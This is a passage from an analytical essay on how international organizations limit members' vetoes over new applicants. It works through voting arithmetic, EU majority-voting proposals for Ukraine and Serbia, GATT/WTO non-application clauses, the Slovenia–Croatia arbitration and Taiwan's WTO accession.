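A closed list of conditions is more likely to limit members' reasons for refusal if the conditions are narrow. Members can cite almost any quarrel as evidence that an applicant is not peace-loving, but it is hard to dispute whether the applicant has an inspection agreement in force. As the 1948 dissenters saw, however, drafters of narrow conditions cannot foresee every good reason for refusing an applicant, and an organization that leaves one out may have to admit a state that it would be wiser to keep waiting.

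Members would also have to give their reasons in writing, naming the condition that the applicant fails. An objection without reasons should not count, since otherwise members would still find it safest to give none. UN procedures make silence more awkward but do not force a vetoing member to identify a condition. If the Council does not recommend an applicant, its rules require it to send the Assembly a special report with the record of the discussion, and since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate after every veto.

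Someone other than the objector then has to establish the facts. The UN committee that examines applications consists of the Security Council's own members, so the same disagreement recurs there. The EU does better because the European Commission, which is not answerable to any single member state, reports on each applicant in detail. Yet Greece could disregard the Commission's repeated recommendations to open talks with North Macedonia and continue to block them.

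An objection that fails this review must therefore have no effect. The simplest way to ensure this is to leave it out of the count, but nobody at the UN can do that. The joint dissent noted that there was no legal machinery for correcting a vote cast contrary to the Charter. An applicant cannot ask the Court for an advisory opinion either, since only authorized UN bodies and agencies may do so. Judge Azevedo thought that refusing a state that had proved its qualifications might violate a right. Gordon suggested that the Court might one day recognize such a right, but it has not done so.

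Suppose an organization had all of these features, and the incumbent that wanted the fishing waters objected that the applicant could not protect confidential data. The incumbent would have to put its objection in writing. Independent examiners would inspect the applicant's systems, and the objection would lapse if they found the systems adequate. The incumbent could still vote against the applicant and try to persuade others to do the same, but it could not block the accession with that objection alone.

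The hardest case for this procedure is a member with a sound reason for refusal that it cannot publish, such as intelligence that the applicant's officials are passing secrets to a third country. The examiners could hear such evidence in private, though a government may not trust them with it. Both sides would also put pressure on the examiners, and a review without a deadline could become another way to delay admission.

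No major organization appears to combine all of these features. The UN has a closed list of conditions, but they are very broad. The EU has capable examiners, but their findings do not bind its members. At the WTO, a duty to give reasons is still only a proposal. The hardest feature to obtain is a rule that invalid objections have no effect, probably because it would weaken the vetoes of the members that would have to agree to it.

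## Changing the vote needed for admission

Changing the voting rule can stop a lone member from blocking an applicant without anyone having to judge that member's reasons. If two-thirds of the members can admit the applicant, an incumbent that objects because it wants some fishing waters can be outvoted whatever reason it gives, if any.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose an organization has *n* members, and each objects to an applicant with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under unanimity the applicant gets in only if nobody objects, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the applicant's chance is about 76% with 27 members, the size of the EU, and about 14% with 193, the size of the UN.

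Under a two-thirds rule, 27 members can admit an applicant over as many as nine objections, and 193 members can do so over as many as 64. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *k* objections as C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. The applicant's chance of admission is the sum of these probabilities over every number of objections the rule allows.

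| Members | Chance that each member objects | Admission under unanimity | Admission under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1% | 76% | Almost certain |
| 27 | 10% | 6% | 99.98% |
| 27 | 30% | Under 0.01% | 73% |
| 193 | 1% | 14% | Almost certain |
| 193 | 10% | Under 0.01% | Almost certain |
| 193 | 30% | Under 0.01% | 85% |

Unanimity gets harder to reach as an organization grows. The European Commission (2026) warned the European Parliament that one or a few members would be more likely to block decisions in a larger Union. With 36 members instead of 27, the 76% in the first row would fall to 70%. Under a two-thirds rule, growth makes approval more likely as long as *p* is well below one third, because objectors are less likely to exceed one third of the members.

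Governments do not decide independently, however. Suppose ten of the 27 members always vote together, and this bloc objects with a probability of 10%, as does each of the other 17 members. The bloc can defeat an applicant by itself under the two-thirds rule, so the chance of admission falls from 99.98% to about 90%. Under unanimity the chance rises from 6% to 15%, because only 18 separate decisions now have to be favorable. Bloc voting therefore makes a majority rule less of an improvement than the table suggests. In 1947, for example, the Western side kept Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania out of the UN by denying them a majority, without using a veto.

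The rule also affects how often members object. An incumbent gains little leverage from an objection that cannot succeed, so it has less reason to raise an unrelated dispute. But a member that used to let another cast the veto may now have to oppose the applicant openly. Subotić and Cvetanova expect majority voting to make governments rely less on others to voice their objections. Recorded objections could therefore increase even as fewer succeed.

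### Forty-nine decisions in the EU

In a June 2025 paper for the Belgrade think tank CEP, Subotić and Cvetanova count at least 49 decisions that each member can veto between the opening and closing of EU accession talks. With 27 members, that makes 1,323 opportunities to block an applicant. Bruegel counts more than 150 veto points, presumably because it divides the process more finely.

The 49 decisions begin with reports that compare the applicant's laws with the EU's. Members then set opening benchmarks, the reforms the applicant must complete before talks start on a cluster of chapters. They decide whether the applicant has met the benchmarks, open the cluster, set and check further benchmarks, and close the chapters one at a time. The count excludes decisions made before the talks, such as granting candidate status, and the ratifications after them.

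The EU's treaties require unanimity for very few of these votes. *A Europe that Acts* (Nechev and Dimitrov, 2026) points out that Article 49 requires it for the membership application and the final terms of accession, but sets no voting rule for the steps in between. Unanimity at those steps comes from the negotiating frameworks and from habit. The members could drop it without amending a treaty, although they would all have to agree to revise the frameworks.

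An organization can reduce the number of vetoes by taking fewer decisions. In 2020 the EU grouped its 35 negotiating chapters into six clusters so that members could open several chapters at once, though each decision still needed every member's agreement.

In 2024, Germany and Slovenia proposed using qualified majority voting for some of the decisions that still require unanimity. In the EU, a qualified majority is 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the population. The change would apply to the steps up to the opening of a cluster, while closing chapters would still require unanimity. By Subotić and Cvetanova's count, it would cut each member's opportunities to veto from 49 to 36, and the total from 1,323 to 972.

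This change would leave three-quarters of the vetoes in place, so it would help less than it might seem. If each member had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting at each decision, an applicant's chance of getting through the talks without a block would rise from 27% to 38%. The real figures must be different, since a government that objects once is likely to object again.

Members also use the later vetoes. In 2024 Montenegro's parliament passed a resolution on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp in Croatia. Croatia condemned the resolution and blocked Montenegro from closing its chapter on foreign, security and defence policy. The German–Slovenian proposal would not have prevented this, because Montenegro had already opened all its chapters.

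In the bargaining model, a member needs only one veto to demand a concession, and a late veto may give it more leverage than an early one. By then the applicant has completed most of its reforms, so it has more to gain from making one last concession than it had at the start. Removing the early vetoes would probably help mainly by letting the applicant begin reforming and negotiating while the dispute continues. It would also give a member fewer opportunities to demand a concession, though many would remain.

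### Ukraine and Serbia

Hungary's block on Ukraine is the clearest case of one EU member holding up the early steps toward admission. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary refused to let Ukraine open the fundamentals cluster, which covers the courts, basic rights and democratic institutions, and cited the treatment of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. This also held back Moldova, because the EU was handling the two applications together. In March 2026, Nechev and Dimitrov saw no sign that Hungary would lift its veto. António Costa, the president of the European Council, was looking for a way to use majority voting instead.

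Orbán then lost power in the April 2026 election. The EU opened the fundamentals cluster with Moldova on 15 June, according to the European Council (2026), which is made up of the EU's leaders. Ukraine moved forward at the same time, after what The New Union Post's *EU enlargement and reforms to feature at the next European Council* (2026) described as a two-year stall. On 13 October the EU opened talks with Ukraine on the internal market and on competitiveness and inclusive growth, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026).

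The voting rule did not change during these months, so it cannot explain why the block ended. The most likely cause is the change of government, because Orbán had refused for about two years and the new government agreed within a few months. But Ukraine also had to make concessions on the Hungarian minority, and in October the new government, which has the same veto Orbán's had, was still withholding its consent to the last two clusters.

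Majority voting would have ended the first block sooner. The other 26 members made up 96.3% of member states and 97.9% of the EU's population, far above any threshold under discussion. The EU had finished comparing Ukraine's laws with its own in this area by June 2025, so it could probably have opened the cluster a year earlier.

Serbia's case is less one-sided. Eight members had blocked the opening of its cluster on competitiveness and inclusive growth: Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Sweden. The Commission had reported four years in a row that Serbia met the benchmarks. Several members were worried about Serbia's democratic decline and its failure to follow EU foreign policy. The cluster was still closed as of June 2025.

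Subotić and Cvetanova calculate that the eight countries have only about 11% of the EU's population, so an ordinary qualified majority could have opened the cluster without them. But they recommend a reinforced qualified majority as a compromise with governments that fear being outvoted. It requires 72% of member states, which means 20, with at least 65% of the population. (Their paper's summary swaps the two percentages.) Only 19 states remain without the eight objectors, so Serbia would have fallen one vote short.

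Nechev and Dimitrov compare four possible majority rules and apply them to the vote on Ukraine. The table also shows what each rule would have meant for Serbia if all eight objectors had maintained their objections.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Votes needed | Ukraine (26 to 1) | Serbia (19 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | None | All 27 states | Blocked | Blocked |
| German–Slovenian proposal | Steps up to opening a cluster | 15 states with 65% of the population | Opens | Opens |
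| Full majority voting | All steps between the start and end of talks | 15 states with 65% of the population | Opens | Opens |
| "Dutch" model | The same, except closing the fundamentals chapters | 20 states with 65% of the population | Opens | Blocked |
| "Consensus-like" model | All steps between the start and end of talks | 20 states, but any four can block | Opens | Blocked |

The higher thresholds seem to give the better result in both cases. A single government with a bilateral grievance can be overridden, but eight governments can still insist on concerns about democracy and foreign policy, which bear on membership. No one has to examine the governments' reasons, but this makes the filter rough, because eight governments can share a bad reason and one government can be right about an applicant when all the others are wrong.

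A threshold of four objectors might be too easy to reach. Hungary reportedly had silent allies in June 2026, so it might have found three partners if it had needed them. Finding seven would have been much harder.

### Reverse votes and emergency brakes

The political scientist Nikolaos Tzifakis argues that the right voting rule depends on what the members are deciding. He proposes dividing the accession talks into three tracks, each with a different rule. His proposal appeared on 4 October 2026 in *How to Overcome the Veto?*, published by BiEPAG, a group of researchers who study the Balkans and the EU.

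In the regulatory track, members mostly check whether an applicant has adopted detailed EU law on matters such as product standards, transport and the environment. Tzifakis would use a reverse majority vote here, so the Commission's recommendation would take effect after 90 days unless a qualified majority of members voted to reject it. If members agreed to let the applicant apply EU law partially or with a delay, the decision would instead require a reinforced majority.

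A second track covers farming, regional aid and the budget, where members and applicants bargain over money and transitional periods. Members would decide on this track by reinforced majority.

The remaining track would cover the most sensitive subjects, including the fundamentals cluster, foreign policy and bilateral disputes. Members would again decide by reinforced majority, but each would have an emergency brake. A government that cited "vital and stated reasons of national policy" could send the decision to the European Council, where leaders would have to reach consensus.

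Under a reverse vote, a recommendation takes effect unless enough states vote to reject it. At the ordinary threshold, rejection takes at least 15 states, so a recommendation could take effect even if 14 opposed it. Serbia's blocked cluster falls in the regulatory track, and the eight states that opposed opening it could not have kept it closed. They could still have raised their concerns about democracy and foreign policy in the track that covers those subjects. An advantage of Tzifakis's design is that an objection to Serbia's courts would no longer hold up talks on its industrial policy.

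But the design relies heavily on the Commission. If the Commission were too lenient for political reasons, a large minority of members could not correct it until the applicant reached another track or the final vote on accession, which would still require unanimity.

EU members can already slow an applicant down by majority vote. Nechev and Dimitrov note that Montenegro's negotiating framework lets members respond to backsliding by qualified majority, and that Moldova's adds a reverse vote. They argue that members should be able to reward progress under the same rule. A cautious government could answer that admitting a country too early is harder to undo than delaying it. That is a good reason to keep unanimity for the final decision, but a weaker reason to require it for opening a negotiating cluster, which does not admit the country.

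The emergency brake protects applicants less than the other parts of the proposal do. The leaders decide by consensus, so a member keeps its veto and only has to use it at a higher level. It must give a reason and defend it in front of the other leaders, which makes it harder to stand alone. That might be enough to stop an official's minor complaint. But Orbán blocked Ukraine at leaders' meetings and built his domestic campaign around doing so, so having to repeat his objection there would hardly have deterred him. Bulgaria's demand on North Macedonia also concerns minority rights, so it would fall in the one track with a brake.

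The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Enlargement* suggests discouraging obstruction more directly, by combining any move away from unanimity with more openness about national positions and automatic penalties for members that systematically block agreed action. Somebody would then have to decide which blocks were systematic and which were justified. A voting rule has the advantage of not requiring that judgement.

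### What the EU has decided so far

The Commission took up several of these ideas on 6 October 2026 in its communication "Preparing for a wider Union" (COM(2026) 705). It recommends that members take certain interim decisions in accession talks by qualified majority and keep unanimity for admitting a new member. According to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026), the communication also mentions an emergency brake and the Ioannina mechanism, under which a minority nearly large enough to block a decision can ask for further discussion first.

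Press accounts differ on how far the proposal goes. Albanian Daily News gives only the opening of clusters as an example of a majority decision. But SkopjeDiem's *EC Proposes Qualified Majority for Cluster Talks* (2026), which summarizes a presentation by the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, says the change would also cover the closing of chapters. That would make the proposal considerably stronger than the German–Slovenian one. Under such a rule, Croatia alone could not have kept Montenegro's chapter open.

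The Commission also wants to restrain future members. Kos said that new safeguards would prevent them from opposing later applicants over bilateral disputes, according to SkopjeDiem. This could matter a great deal in the Balkans, where each new member may have a dispute with the next applicant. The safeguards would not bind current members, so they would be easier to adopt than majority voting but would not have restrained Greece, Bulgaria or Hungary.

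The communication envisages 15-year safeguard clauses in accession treaties that would let the EU suspend a new member's voting rights for serious breaches of EU values. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, argues that these clauses violate the equality of member states because they would apply to latecomers more broadly, and at lower thresholds, than the procedure that covers existing members. A rule requiring only new members to keep bilateral disputes out of accession decisions is open to a similar objection, even if the rule itself is a good one.

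The communication is not legally binding, as The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) points out, so it is up to the members to act on it. Their leaders discussed it on 15 October and only "took note" of it, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). They agreed that the EU needed internal reforms before it enlarged and repeated that each applicant should advance on its own merits, but they did not adopt a new voting rule.

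Krasniqi's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026) reported that the leaders had asked their governments to analyse the proposals further. According to the New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026), the conclusions showed no sign of a change of approach. Unanimity therefore still applied to the intermediate steps after the meeting.

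### Majorities can be political too

Even if the EU adopted majority voting, an applicant could lose over an unrelated dispute. Kosovo's attempt to join UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, illustrates this. UN members may join UNESCO freely, but other states need a recommendation from its Executive Board and then two-thirds of the votes cast in its General Conference.

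Serbia, which regards Kosovo as part of its own territory, campaigned against the application, arguing that Kosovo could not be trusted to protect the Serbian Orthodox monasteries there. On 9 November 2015, 92 states voted for Kosovo, 50 voted against and 29 abstained. Kosovo was three votes short, and would also have been admitted if four of its opponents had abstained.

The monasteries gave Serbia an argument connected with UNESCO's work, but the vote largely followed governments' positions on whether Kosovo was a state. The simple arithmetic leaves out this kind of bloc voting. The two-thirds rule still made Serbia's task harder. With 92 votes in favour, Serbia needed 46 other states to vote against admission with it, whereas under unanimity it could have blocked Kosovo alone. Finding 46 allies would be very hard in a quarrel over fishing waters, which few other governments care about,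 but many governments already have a position on disputes over statehood, often because they fear separatism at home.

A majority can also admit an applicant and then lose the support of a member it outvoted. On 31 October 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States voted against admission and then stopped paying its dues, which had covered about 22% of UNESCO's budget, because American laws from the 1990s barred payments to any UN agency that gave Palestine full membership. The United States lost its vote in 2013 and left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026, citing Palestine's admission as one reason.

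The United States did not stop Palestine from joining UNESCO, and it gained no concession from Palestine by withholding its funding, but UNESCO still had to cut its programmes. Other members knew about the American laws before they voted, and evidently thought the admission was worth the risk or hoped that Congress would change its mind.

Majority voting therefore shifts leverage towards members whose money or participation an organization cannot easily replace. Georgia could delay Russia's entry into the WTO because the decision was made by consensus, but if it had lost a vote and left, it would not have done much damage. A large contributor can threaten to withdraw under any voting rule. The shift is fairer to applicants in one respect, because far fewer states can make such a threat, but it is less fair to small members, for whom a veto may be the only real source of influence.

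An outvoted EU member can also retaliate outside the accession process, because the long-term budget and most foreign policy decisions still require unanimity. A government that lost a vote on Ukraine could hold up sanctions or spending. Subotić and Cvetanova warn of a similar danger within the accession talks, where a member that loses an early vote may become resentful and block a later step that needs its consent. They recommend continuing to negotiate with the losing side after each vote.

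### Getting veto holders to agree

The EU can replace unanimity in its negotiating frameworks only if every member agrees, including the governments that use their vetoes most and so have the least reason to consent.

Nechev and Dimitrov identify two motives for resisting the change. Some governments worry that the majority will push forward an applicant that is not ready. Keeping unanimity for the fundamentals chapters, or setting a high threshold elsewhere, could reassure them. Other governments want to keep leverage over a neighbour. Nechev and Dimitrov argue that members show enough solidarity for any reasonable national concern to attract a blocking minority, so majority voting would eliminate only abusive vetoes. Dimitrov negotiated North Macedonia's change of name as its foreign minister, so he has first-hand experience of the problem.

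Their argument may be too optimistic, because members can also support an unreasonable demand out of solidarity. EU members have repeatedly adopted one member's position in a dispute as the EU's own, as they did with much of what Cyprus wanted from Turkey. A government that can no longer block a decision alone will work harder to win such support. It would still have to persuade others, and would probably have to moderate its demand to do so, which is an improvement on a veto it can use without persuading anyone.

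Some governments seem ready to give up vetoes they have used. Subotić and Cvetanova list Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden among the reported supporters of the German–Slovenian proposal. All five were blocking Serbia's cluster, which the proposal would have let the other members open. Perhaps they thought speeding up Ukraine's accession mattered more than slowing down Serbia's, or expected to find enough allies to block Serbia anyway.

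Governments wary of enlargement have a different reason to consider reform. France, Germany and the Netherlands worry that a new member could elect an obstructive government and block EU policy, as Hungary did under Orbán, according to a Politico report cited in European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). These governments might accept faster accession talks in return for limits on vetoes after accession. A member that values its veto over a neighbour's accession would need some other incentive.

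Nechev and Dimitrov therefore expect progress only as part of a wider bargain that includes compromises in other policy areas. They also mention that EU members have a duty of sincere cooperation, and that someone could ask the Court of Justice to rule that a veto had breached it, though they consider this politically difficult. In a wider bargain, the objectors could demand concessions for giving up their veto power, just as they now do for lifting a veto, but the EU would at least make those concessions only once instead of at each step of each accession.

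## Handling the dispute outside the admission vote

Members that value their vetoes are unlikely to vote to give them up, but an organization can keep its voting rule and give the objector another way to protect its interest. The applicant then joins while the dispute continues or is referred to a third party. NATO did something similar when it began planning each partnership individually, which let Turkey continue its dispute with Austria without delaying other countries' partnerships.

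### Refusing relations with a newcomer

A non-application clause lets a member refuse treaty relations with a newcomer without blocking its entry. The two countries belong to the same organization but have no duties to each other under its treaty.

The GATT's members adopted such a clause in exchange for giving up their veto over accession. The October 1947 text required a unanimous vote to admit a new member. Early in 1948 the members lowered the requirement to two-thirds, but some delegates pointed out that a majority could then force a country into a trade agreement it did not want. The members therefore added Article XXXV, as the WTO's *Article XXXV Non-Application of the Agreement Between Particular Contracting Parties* explains. It let two countries not apply the GATT to each other if they had not begun tariff negotiations with each other and either withheld its consent when the newcomer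 joined. A member could vote to admit a country and still refuse to apply the GATT to it, as Cuba did with several applicants in 1951.

Japan's accession was the biggest test of Article XXXV. Eighteen members negotiated tariffs with Japan in the first half of 1955, and it joined on 10 September, according to the United Nations' *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. Fourteen others invoked the article: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Cuba, France, Haiti, India, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Rhodesia and Nyasaland, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

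Many of these governments feared cheap Japanese exports. In Australia, the minister O'Sullivan warned in *Letter From O'Sullivan To Menzies* (1955) that applying the GATT would oblige the country to give Japanese goods unqualified most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning tariffs as low as those on any other foreign country's goods. Menzies, the prime minister, pointed out in *Submission 484 To Cabinet By Menzies* that Australia could support Japan's entry and still use the clause. Australia would also gain a little from the tariff cuts Japan had agreed with other members.

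Japan could not have joined if all fourteen had withheld their votes. The GATT had 33 members by the WTO's count, so approval took 22 votes, and only 19 members had not invoked the clause. At least three governments must therefore have voted to admit a country with which they refused to have GATT relations. (The United Nations' figures imply 34 members, which gives the same answer.)

Brazil withdrew its refusal first, in 1957, and twelve of the fourteen had done so by the end of 1964. The other two, Austria and South Africa, followed in 1976 and 1985. The WTO's records are inconsistent on Haiti, listing its refusal both as withdrawn in 1958 and as still in force in 1995. Britain withdrew in April 1963, after a commercial treaty had given it the right to restrict sudden surges of Japanese goods. The clause thus gave Britain some leverage, but only over access to its own market.

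The refusals also spread when British, French and Belgian colonies became independent and inherited their former rulers' positions. More than thirty new states joined GATT without GATT relations with Japan, and Mali did not end its refusal until 1993. Most of these countries probably had little to fear from Japanese competition, so a clause of this kind should expire unless the member renews it.

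Bangladesh's 1972 applications to the UN and the GATT allow a direct comparison between a veto and Article XXXV. At the UN, China vetoed Bangladesh's admission on behalf of its ally Pakistan, and Bangladesh stayed out until 1974. In the GATT, Pakistan could only invoke Article XXXV to refuse to apply the agreement to Bangladesh. It did so in December 1972, and Bangladesh became a member anyway. Pakistan withdrew its refusal in January 1975.

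### Turkey and Armenia

The WTO kept the clause as Article XIII of its founding agreement but dropped the condition about tariff negotiations. A member now only has to give notice before the members approve the newcomer's terms, so it can bargain for concessions and then refuse WTO relations anyway. The United States did this to Mongolia in 1996, as *US Excludes Mongolia from WTO Benefits* (Raghavan, 1996) reported. At the time, American law made normal trade relations with communist and formerly communist countries conditional on their emigration policies. This explains why the United States made nine of the twelve refusals counted in *Tensions Between Armenia and Turkey at World Trade Organization* (Papyan, 2022).

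Turkey made another of the twelve. It had closed its border with Armenia in 1993, during Armenia's war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and it sat on the working party that examined Armenia's application. Markarian and Danielyan report in *Armenia Not To Challenge Turkish Blockade After WTO Entry* that Turkey opposed Armenia's entry in 2002 and demanded, among other things, a guarantee that Armenia would not later veto Azerbaijan.

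The sequence of documents suggests how the two sides settled this:

- On 20 November 2002 Armenia promised in a letter to the WTO not to impede Azerbaijan's accession.
- The next day the working party adopted its report on Armenia and took note of the letter.
- On 3 December Turkey gave notice that it would not apply the WTO agreements to Armenia.
- On 10 December the General Council approved Armenia's terms. The WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (2003) record no objection from Turkey.

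Armenian officials did not confirm a deal, but an unnamed American source told Markarian and Danielyan that some moves "in recognition of Turkey's positions" had cleared the way for Armenia's entry. Turkey seems to have used its power to block for as long as that could win a promise, then used the clause to avoid the obligations that entry would have created.

These obligations mattered because WTO rules give members the right to send goods through each other's territory by the most convenient route. Turkey's notice removed that right for Armenia, along with its right to bring a WTO case against Turkey. Armenia could have given a similar notice but did not.

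The refusal was still in force in 2022, according to Papyan. Relations have improved since, with little involvement from the WTO. In November 2026 Armenia's foreign minister said the two countries had begun to clear each other's goods through customs directly, though the goods still travelled through Georgia because the border was closed (ARKA's *Armenia and Turkey have transitioned to direct customs clearance for mutual trade*).

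### What the clause cannot do

Georgia could have used the same clause against Russia in 2011 but would have gained almost nothing. Russia would still have joined the WTO and would have lost only its WTO rights in the small Georgian market. Georgia also wanted Russia to follow WTO rules on transparency and customs, but using the clause would have released Russia from any duty to follow them towards Georgia.

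The fishing example shows roughly how much less leverage the objector has with a non-application clause than with a veto. Membership is worth 100 to the applicant, but suppose that only 3 of this comes from its relations with the objector. With a veto, the objector can threaten to withhold all 100 and so obtain the fishing waters, which are worth 30 to the applicant. With a non-application clause, it can withhold only 3, so the applicant keeps the waters.

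This helps the organization because an objector can still protect itself but can no longer block what the other members want to give the applicant. An objector with a veto therefore has little reason to settle for the clause. The drafters dealt with this in 1948 by adopting the clause and the two-thirds rule together. The WTO has the clause but still decides accessions by consensus, so a member can use either the clause or its veto, whichever serves it better.

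The clause also works only for obligations that two countries can set aside between themselves. Australia could charge Japanese goods a higher tariff without changing what it charged anyone else, but a country cannot keep a promise not to build chemical weapons towards some members and break it towards one. Two members of an organization like the OPCW that refused relations with each other would also still share a budget and inspectors, and would still vote on common decisions.

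Human rights treaties raise the same problem. When Palestine joined the convention against racial discrimination in 2014, Israel declared that it had no treaty relations with Palestine. In 2019 the convention's supervisory committee decided it could hear Palestine's complaint against Israel, reasoning that such treaties exist to protect people, not to exchange benefits between governments. Israel rejected this view, which is debatable, but a body that inspects dangerous activities would have at least as good a reason to adopt it.

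### Sending the quarrel to a tribunal

A non-application clause leaves the dispute unresolved. If the objector wants it settled, the two governments can take it to a court or arbitrators while the accession continues. Slovenia and Croatia tried this in 2009.

Slovenia and Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991 without an agreed border. They disagreed most over Piran Bay, at the northern end of the Adriatic, where Slovenia has a short coast. A line down the middle of the bay would have enclosed Slovenia's waters between those of Croatia and Italy. Foreign ministers negotiated without success in 1998 and 1999, and William Perry, a former US defence secretary, mediated until 1999. In July 2001 the two prime ministers agreed on a border, but a committee of the Croatian parliament rejected it, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *In the Matter of an Arbitration Under the Arbitration Agreement*.

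Slovenia joined the EU in 2004 and so gained a veto over Croatia's accession. In 2008 it blocked Croatia's talks on several chapters. The Slovenia Times reports that Slovenia wanted Croatia to withdraw from the talks all documents, such as maps, that might prejudge the border. The block lasted nearly ten months, until a political agreement in October 2009, and the two prime ministers signed the arbitration agreement in Stockholm on 4 November (Agence Europe's *Arbitration agreement signed* (2009)).

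The *Arbitration Agreement between the Government of Croatia and the Government of Slovenia* (2009), published by the Croatian Foreign Ministry, dealt with Slovenia's complaint in a single article. No document that either side had presented unilaterally in the EU talks could influence the tribunal or commit either side on the border, so Croatia did not have to withdraw its maps. In return, Slovenia had to lift its reservations on every chapter "where the obstacle is related to the dispute".

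The two governments also had to agree on what to ask the tribunal. It was to determine the land and sea border, "Slovenia's junction to the High Sea" and the rules for using the waters concerned, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitration Between the Republic of Croatia and the Republic of Slovenia*. It had to apply international law to the border, but for the junction it could also consider fairness and good neighbourly relations. Slovenia gained from this wording, which assumed that some kind of junction existed. Croatia gained the resumption of its accession talks before the arbitrators began work on the case.

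Each country appointed one of the five arbitrators, and the two countries were to choose the other three together from a European Commission list. If they could not agree, the president of the International Court of Justice would choose. The procedural deadlines began only when Croatia signed its EU accession treaty, according to the Croatian Foreign Ministry, so the arbitration could not delay Croatia's accession talks.

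The agreement ended the block. Croatia signed its accession treaty in December 2011 and joined in July 2013. But the agreement covered only the border, and Slovenia still had to ratify the treaty. It held off over a second dispute until March 2013, when the two governments reached an understanding about Ljubljanska banka, a Yugoslav-era bank that owed money to Croatian savers.

The arbitration went badly as a way of settling the border. In July 2015 newspapers published recordings in which Slovenia's arbitrator discussed the tribunal's confidential deliberations with an official working on Slovenia's case. Both resigned, and Croatia's parliament voted to leave the arbitration. The tribunal replaced its members and ruled in June 2016 that Slovenia had broken the agreement, but not seriously enough to let Croatia end it. The final award, on 29 June 2017, gave Slovenia roughly three-quarters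 of the bay and a corridor through Croatian waters for ships and aircraft going to and from Slovenia.

Croatia refused to carry out the award, and Slovenia could no longer veto its membership. Slovenia sued Croatia in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in January 2020 that it had no jurisdiction because the border obligations came from international law, not EU law. An annex on fishing in Croatia's accession treaty referred to the award, but the judges considered the reference too neutral to create a duty.

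Croatia's refusal shows that an objector takes a large risk if it gives up its veto before the ruling, although Croatia had a serious grievance about the recordings and other newcomers might not ignore an award they disliked. Waiting for the award would have removed that risk but delayed Croatia's entry by about four years. It would be better for the accession treaty to oblige both countries to carry out the award, so that the organization's court could enforce it. This only works in organizations that have such a court.

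The dispute must also be one that a tribunal can decide by applying the law. Judges can draw a border or decide whether an import ban breaks a trade agreement, but they have no legal standard for deciding whether Macedonian is a separate language.

### A name that settles nothing

Status-neutral wording allowed Taiwan to join the WTO even though China regards the island as part of its territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The GATT was open to "governments", including those acting for a separate customs territory with full control of its own trade, so Taiwan could apply without claiming to be a state. It did so in 1990 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a name that lists the islands whose customs it ran. WTO members call it Chinese Taipei.

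In September 1992 the chairman of the GATT Council announced terms that all members had accepted, which the WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession* reproduces. All members had "acknowledged the view" that there was only one China, which did not commit them to sharing it. The Council would set up a working party on Chinese Taipei and examine its report independently of the report on China, but it would approve China's terms first.

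Admitting China first met its demand that Taiwan not enter the WTO ahead of it. But China could have vetoed Taiwan's admission if it had become a member before the decision. The WTO avoided this by approving China's terms on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day, a month before China's membership began on 11 December. Taiwan joined as Chinese Taipei on 1 January 2002.

Within a year, Chinese Taipei was using ordinary membership rights against China. When the General Council reviewed China's compliance in December 2002, Chinese Taipei's delegate said his delegation had made ten written submissions and had questioned Chinese experts at length. He also praised China's efforts.

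A neutral name works only if the organization's rules allow the applicant to join under it. The World Health Organization admits only states as full members, so Taiwan could attend its annual assembly only as an invited observer. The invitations began in 2009 and stopped after 2016, when a government that China distrusted took office in Taipei. Membership under a neutral name is much more secure because it doesn't depend on a yearly invitation.

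The organization must also be able to do its work without answering the disputed question. A tariff, for example, applies to goods that cross a customs border, whoever is sovereign on either side. But border checks at South Ossetia held up the Swiss-mediated agreement between Georgia and Russia, because any arrangement for them would have favored one side's position in the dispute.

The text should also specify who has to use the name and where. Resolution 817 did not settle this for North Macedonia's provisional name, and Greece was still arguing the point in The Hague eighteen years later. The settlement on Taiwan did not end such arguments either. In 2003 China wanted Taipei's mission in Geneva to take a humbler title, like those of Hong Kong and Macau, but this dispute was only about the title and did not affect Taiwan's trading rights.

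Finally, compromise wording works only if the objector can accept it and still get something it wants. China also wanted to join the organization, and it could tell its public that Taiwan had entered as a customs territory of one China. If the objector mainly wants to keep the applicant out, or to make it say something humiliating, no wording will satisfy both sides.

### Promises made in advance

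An incumbent can also promise beforehand not to object. Greece did so in the Interim Accord, and the 2011 judgment against it shows what the text of such a promise has to cover.

The incumbent's promise should cover more than voting, because many organizations never vote on admission. A good clause would bar the incumbent from preventing or delaying the accession at any stage, whether by voting against it, withholding consensus, refusing to ratify or asking other members to object. The clause should apply whatever reason the incumbent gives, with a short list of exceptions, which might include a finding by independent examiners that the applicant fails a particular condition. Otherwise, an incumbent that has promised not to object over a border dispute could object over the applicant's courts instead.

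The agreement must also specify what happens if the applicant breaches it. Greece claimed that its neighbour had breached theirs first, and the Court had to examine each accusation. The safest course is to keep the incumbent's promise in force until a tribunal rules that it has lapsed.

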